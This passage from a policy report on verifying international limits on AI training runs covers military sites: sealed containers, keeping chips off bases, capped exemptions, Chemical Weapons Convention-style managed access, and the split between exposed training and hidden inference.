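They could also combine the containers with Shavit's random sampling. Suppose a public draw recalls 17 of the 174 containers each year, and inspectors always recognize tampering. If the army has altered the 26 containers it needs for the forbidden run, the draw has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If it has altered only five, the chance is 41%.

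Sealed containers are more promising for limits on large training runs than for rules that a cheat could break with a few chips, because a yearly random sample of 17 containers would miss a single altered one nine times out of ten. Aarne and Petrie note that tampering with one device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and tampering with a few could be enough to run one in forbidden ways.

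## Separating, exempting or inspecting military sites

A sealed container protects an army's secrets only if its seal can withstand a state that has studied it for years, and nobody has built such a seal. More simply, governments can keep AI hardware off military bases, exempt some of it from the agreement, or admit inspectors to a base under rules about what they may look at. These options need little new technology, but armies and their rivals might still reject them.

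### Keeping AI hardware off military bases

An inspector learns little from seeing a row of AI servers but could learn a great deal from seeing a new radar or the inside of a weapons workshop. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore advises states to adopt a policy now of keeping AI hardware away from such places where possible. A government that waits may later have to choose between moving a data center in a hurry and refusing inspections.

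Scher and Thiergart give the same advice and think governments could follow it within one to two years. They also recommend separating AI chips from other computers, because measuring a building's total power use does not distinguish AI work from other heavy computing.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. In March 2026 the Army chose two companies for exclusive talks about building commercial data centers on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The Army expected the Fort Bliss data center to start operating in fiscal year 2027, which began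 in October 2026, and the Dugway one two years later. Neither deal was final at the time.

Companies would pay for and run data centers on Army land, and the Army would get access to computing power in exchange, Nieberg reports in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (2026). The Air Force made a similar offer of land at five bases in 2025.

In November 2026 the Army invited proposals for nine bases, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and several depots. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the leases would last 25 years, with the Army able to extend them, and that proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army will not consider a data center without a power plant, according to the solicitation quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). A lease signed in 2027 would run until 2052, so these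 projects could determine for a generation how easy American AI hardware is to inspect.

If the Army shares a campus with companies, counting the chips there can reveal military activity, which a count at a purely commercial site would not. Suppose a campus holds 100,000 chips and companies rent 80,000 of them under public contracts. A Chinese inspector who confirms the total also learns that the Army uses about 20,000. If the companies' share falls to 65,000 a month later, China may infer that the Army is preparing an operation.

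Shared electricity could cause a similar problem. According to Cook, the leased site must restore power within an hour if the public grid fails, and keep it on for at least 14 days. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as a duty to keep the base itself running. If one plant supplies both the chips and the base, inspectors who checked its output to estimate the number of chips could also learn how much power the base uses, and an attacker who destroyed it would cut off power to both the chips and the base.

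Military use also makes a commercial data center a more likely target. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage, although the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians. Iran's news agency cited only suspected military use after the country's strikes on Amazon's data centers. The planned military use at Fort Bliss is already public, because the Army has announced that the project will provide computing for its forces. Fort Hood's proposed parcels include land within half a mile of homes and businesses, according to Nieberg.

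Good planning could reduce some of these problems. CyrusOne's parcel would take up less than 0.2% of Dugway, which covers about 800,000 acres, so the Army could give it a separate fence and entrance. International inspectors have already worked at two of the nine bases in the November offer, Pine Bluff Arsenal and Blue Grass Army Depot, where they monitored the destruction of stored chemical weapons. That work ended in 2010 at Pine Bluff and in 2023 at Blue Grass.

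Keeping all AI hardware off military sites would not suit armed forces well. Bases already have guards, secure communications and staff with security clearances, which a commercial campus would have to provide from scratch. Some AI hardware also has to be in a command post, on a ship or with an air defense unit.

Separation can help an attacker find the military hardware. In the running example, China has 20 military computing sites that an enemy cannot tell apart from 180 others, and an average of 18.4 of them survive an attack with 20 weapons. Suppose China moves all civilian AI hardware off its bases and leaves the military hardware on them. If only 40 bases could hold such a site, the enemy has 40 candidates instead of 200, and an average of 12 military sites survive the same attack. China could avoid this by moving the military hardware to commercial sites too, but those sites would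 then become more attractive targets.

### Exempting military hardware

A government could protect its military sites by leaving them out of the agreement, so that it would not have to report their locations or admit inspectors. But it could then carry out the forbidden training run on exempt hardware and call it military research. The verifier could not check that claim, because the chips would look the same either way and the exemption would keep inspectors away from the records.

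*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests exemptions mainly as a starting point. A state could ask to exempt a limited number of sites or workloads, and the limits could tighten over the years. This would let an army see whether inspections of civilian sites leaked secrets before its own hardware was inspected. The report also considers a system that perfectly monitors 80% of a country's hardware, and concludes that whether the other 20% matters depends on the political reasons for the agreement.

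In the running example, if China has a million chips as fast as an H100, exempting the other 20%, or 200,000 chips, would allow it to finish the forbidden run of 10^26 operations in two weeks. The table shows how long the run would take under smaller caps, using the earlier figure of about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Exempt chips | Share of China's million chips | Time to finish the forbidden run |
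|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20% | 2 weeks |
| 30,000 | 3% | 96 days |
| 7,900 | 0.8% | 1 year |
| 1,580 | 0.16% | 5 years |
| 300 | 0.03% | 26 years |

The right cap depends on how long the agreement has to prevent such a run. For a five-year agreement, the cap has to stay below about 1,580 chips, because 7,900 chips could complete five runs in that time. Reviewing the exemption every year would not help, since engineers can save a half-trained model and continue after the review.

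Exempt chips also add to any chips the verifier has failed to account for. If the factory records leave 1,000 chips unexplained, a five-year agreement can exempt only 580 more. An army that wants a larger exemption therefore benefits from accurate records of everyone else's chips.

A cap of 1,580 H100s would give an army very little computing power compared with what the US Army is planning. The average site on Epoch AI's map draws about 160 megawatts, enough for roughly 160,000 H100s, or a hundred times the cap. But an army that mostly runs finished models could still do a lot under the cap. Each of the newest racks matches nearly 150 H100s, so the cap would allow ten, which together could hold more than 20 copies of the largest leading models. That might be enough for intelligence analysts at a headquarters, though probably not for a whole army.

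The agreement would have to cap computing performance instead of the number of chips, or an army could replace its exempt chips with faster ones every two years. It would also have to account for better algorithms. If they halved the operations needed for a given model each year, a run under the limit in the fourth year could produce a model that would have needed eight times as many operations in the first. Every limit on operations has this problem, but it is worse for exempt hardware because nobody can look at the results.

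The verifier could enforce the cap without visiting any exempt site. Inspectors at the factory gate would count the chips the army took under its exemption, but would not track them after that. Once the army reached its cap, it would have to hand over old chips for shredding before taking more.

Exempting military chips leaves a loophole for hidden sites. Suppose American intelligence discovers an undeclared hall with 5,000 chips and China replies that they are exempt. To prevent false claims of this kind, China could commit to a sealed list of the exempt chips' serial numbers when the chips leave the factory. If challenged, it would have to open the entries for the chips in that hall and show a sample of the chips. If the serial numbers were not on the list, China would have broken the agreement. If they were, the United States would have confirmed the location of a military site, so the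 agreement would have to limit the number of these challenges too.

The size of an exemption may also reveal how much of a country's computing goes to military AI, as the Oxford researchers point out. The two governments could avoid this by giving each other the same cap, regardless of what their militaries need, and not asking how much of it each side uses.

Exceptions can be subject to oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for some training runs above the strict limit, which the body would then oversee. An army might use such an exception for a project it was willing to acknowledge, but it would not use one to keep a project secret.

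Setting any cap also means judging how much cheating would matter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* leaves open whether defeating a slowdown would take one secret training run or several, and how large they would have to be. Until governments answer that, they cannot know whether a cap of 7,900 is harmless or far too high.

### Inspecting a base without seeing everything

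The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, addresses a similar problem, since a state could hide nerve gas on a secret base. Any member can request a challenge inspection at any place on another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but it may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate how far the inspectors may go and what they may do. The host can remove secret papers, cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. Escorts can lead the inspectors around unrelated work, and the host can ask them to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the host keeps the inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concerns another way.

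The convention sets deadlines for each stage. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside within 108 hours. The inspection then lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

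These deadlines would work better for AI hardware than for AI activity. A host that received only the minimum notice and used all the time allowed would have five days before inspectors entered. To remove 30,000 chips in racks of 72, it would have to disconnect 417 racks, each weighing more than a ton, and it would have only about a day before the record of vehicles began. But it could stop a forbidden training run and erase the evidence in minutes, and the chips would look the same as before. Chemical weapons, by contrast, can leave traces on walls and in soil.

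The convention's permission to switch off computers would also cause problems in a server hall, where inspectors need to check the computers themselves. An agreement on AI would need different rules about what the host may cover. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare data centers with their design plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities. This could expose hidden rooms with undeclared chips. The table combines this with other checks that inspectors could make while the host protected unrelated secrets.

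| What inspectors do | What the host may keep hidden | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Count racks and read a random sample of serial numbers | Screens, users' names and other equipment | Whether the chips match the declaration |
| Compare the rooms with the building plans | The contents of rooms without enough power or cooling for AI hardware | Whether there is a hidden hall |
| Trace cables and measure the speed of outside connections | The data on the cables | Whether the hall could join a large training run |
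| Examine cameras and seals left on the last visit | Everything outside the cameras' agreed view | Whether anyone has moved chips since then |

Inspectors could check a covered cabinet for hidden computing power without seeing inside it, by examining its power cable and cooling pipes. A rack of 72 chips draws about 125 kilowatts, so if the cable and pipes could support only a few kilowatts, the cabinet could not be running a full rack.

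Limiting the speed of outside connections is especially useful for chips that the military uses for inference. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. As with the containers, a slow connection is enough for inference but hampers training across several groups. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete the forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the equipment but would not need to see the army's software or queries.

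Continuous monitoring could be similarly limited. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes sensors that detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals and send the verifier only an alarm. On a military base, these sensors would need testing against the army's own equipment, since a radar could set off a radio sensor. The paper also suggests that the host could require inspection teams with people from different backgrounds, who would watch each other for spying.

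Aarne and Petrie discuss how a sensitive site could prove a claim about its computing without revealing the computations. Their example is a biological laboratory that uses powerful chips to analyze dangerous data and wants to assure outsiders that it is not training AI models on that data. Tamper-resistant processors beside the chips could confirm this, if other measures kept the data from leaving the building. Once both governments trusted the processors, an army that refused to let inspectors into a room could offer similar evidence as its "other way" of settling the inspectors' concerns.

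However, managed access has a more basic weakness for an army with hidden hardware, because inspectors have to go to the site. The host can cover a machine or lead them past a workshop, but it cannot hide the base's location from them. Managed access therefore suits places such as Fort Bliss, where the location is public but the neighboring facilities are secret. It would be much harder to accept at an unlisted command post.

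The chemical treaty is also less reassuring than its text suggests. In its first 25 years in force, no government requested a challenge inspection. The right to demand one may have deterred some cheating, but nobody has seen whether a great power would open a secret base to a rival within 108 hours during a crisis.

### Exposed training and hidden inference

Inspectors might not need to visit the most secret sites if armies did nothing there that the agreement restricted. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines such an arrangement in a footnote. The two states in the agreement would train large models only in big data centers at known locations. Their armies could run finished models in hidden containers, and the verifier would check only that the containers were not used for training.

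The arrangement assumes both states believe that the balance of power between them shifts mainly through developing better AI rather than using it. Each would then care most about the other's training, which would be easy to monitor. Each could leave the other's hidden hardware uninspected, because more inference would not upset the balance.

The Oxford researchers think this could also make a first strike less attractive. If China left the agreement and began training a much more powerful model, the United States could attack the known training sites, and China would know this before it left. But the United States could not disarm China's forces in the same attack. In the running example, 20 weapons, four for each of the five known training sites, would almost certainly destroy all five. All 20 of China's hidden inference sites would survive, and China could use them to direct its retaliation.

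The footnote draws on work by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux about why shifts in power lead to war. A state may attack a rival that is about to grow stronger because it cannot trust the rival to keep its promises afterwards. The two may avoid war if they can bargain beforehand over the source of that strength, such as a training site. Keeping the site open to monitoring and attack makes the bargain easier to enforce.

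Attacking the training site after the model is finished would achieve less than this reasoning suggests, because it would not destroy copies stored elsewhere. A copy fits on ordinary storage drives, and the army could load it into its hidden containers within hours. The exposed sites therefore give a rival leverage over the next model, but not over existing ones.

Hidden containers could also become training sites if a state left the agreement. The earlier fleet of 174 containers would have about as much computing power as 205,000 H100s. If China brought the containers together and connected them properly, it could finish the forbidden run in two weeks. Satellites would probably notice 174 megawatts of computers in one place, but the United States would have little time to respond. To make the run take at least 96 days, the agreement would have to limit the hidden fleet to about 26 containers.

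The assumption that inference does not shift power is even more doubtful. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write software and help with AI research. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more computing power could use it for inference, running AI research assistants that would find better algorithms and so make the next assistants more capable. This could continue even if both states obeyed a limit on training runs. Aarne and Petrie add that better AI might change military power directly, for example through cyber operations or persuasion, without any new weapons.

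If each chip in the 174 containers produces roughly 1,000 tokens per second and an agent needs 50, the chips could run about two million agents at once. If even a small fraction of those agents did useful research, they might outnumber the human researchers at any AI company. Companies are also planning large inference sites, such as the one DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia.

The need to test new algorithms puts some limits on what hidden agents could achieve, because tests often involve training. If the containers could not train models, the agents would have to send promising ideas to a known site, where the verifier could see the larger experiments. Small experiments would be harder to catch because they might need only a few chips.

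Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and engineers use the successful attempts to improve it. These attempts are inference and can take a large share of the computing. Hidden containers could run this inference and send the results to a training site as text, which would fit through a slow connection. The training site would then report fewer operations than the model's training required.

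An agreement could close this gap without requiring anyone to open the containers. It could count the operations used to produce training data toward the limit and require the known training site to show where its data came from. If the site could not account for a large batch of attempts, the verifier could refuse to approve the run.

Limiting the use of inference for research would be harder, because an agent improving an algorithm looks much like one writing any other software. Aarne and Petrie suggest capping the total computing power that each state may deploy in data centers. A cap would weaken the feedback loop and could rely on tracking the chip supply, but it would restrict businesses as well as armies, and the state with more chips would have to give up more.

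Without such a cap, the threat to destroy exposed training sites would gradually become a weaker deterrent. A state whose hidden agents kept improving its AI could lose those sites and still pull ahead. Its rival, knowing this, might attack before the state had enough hidden agents to do so.
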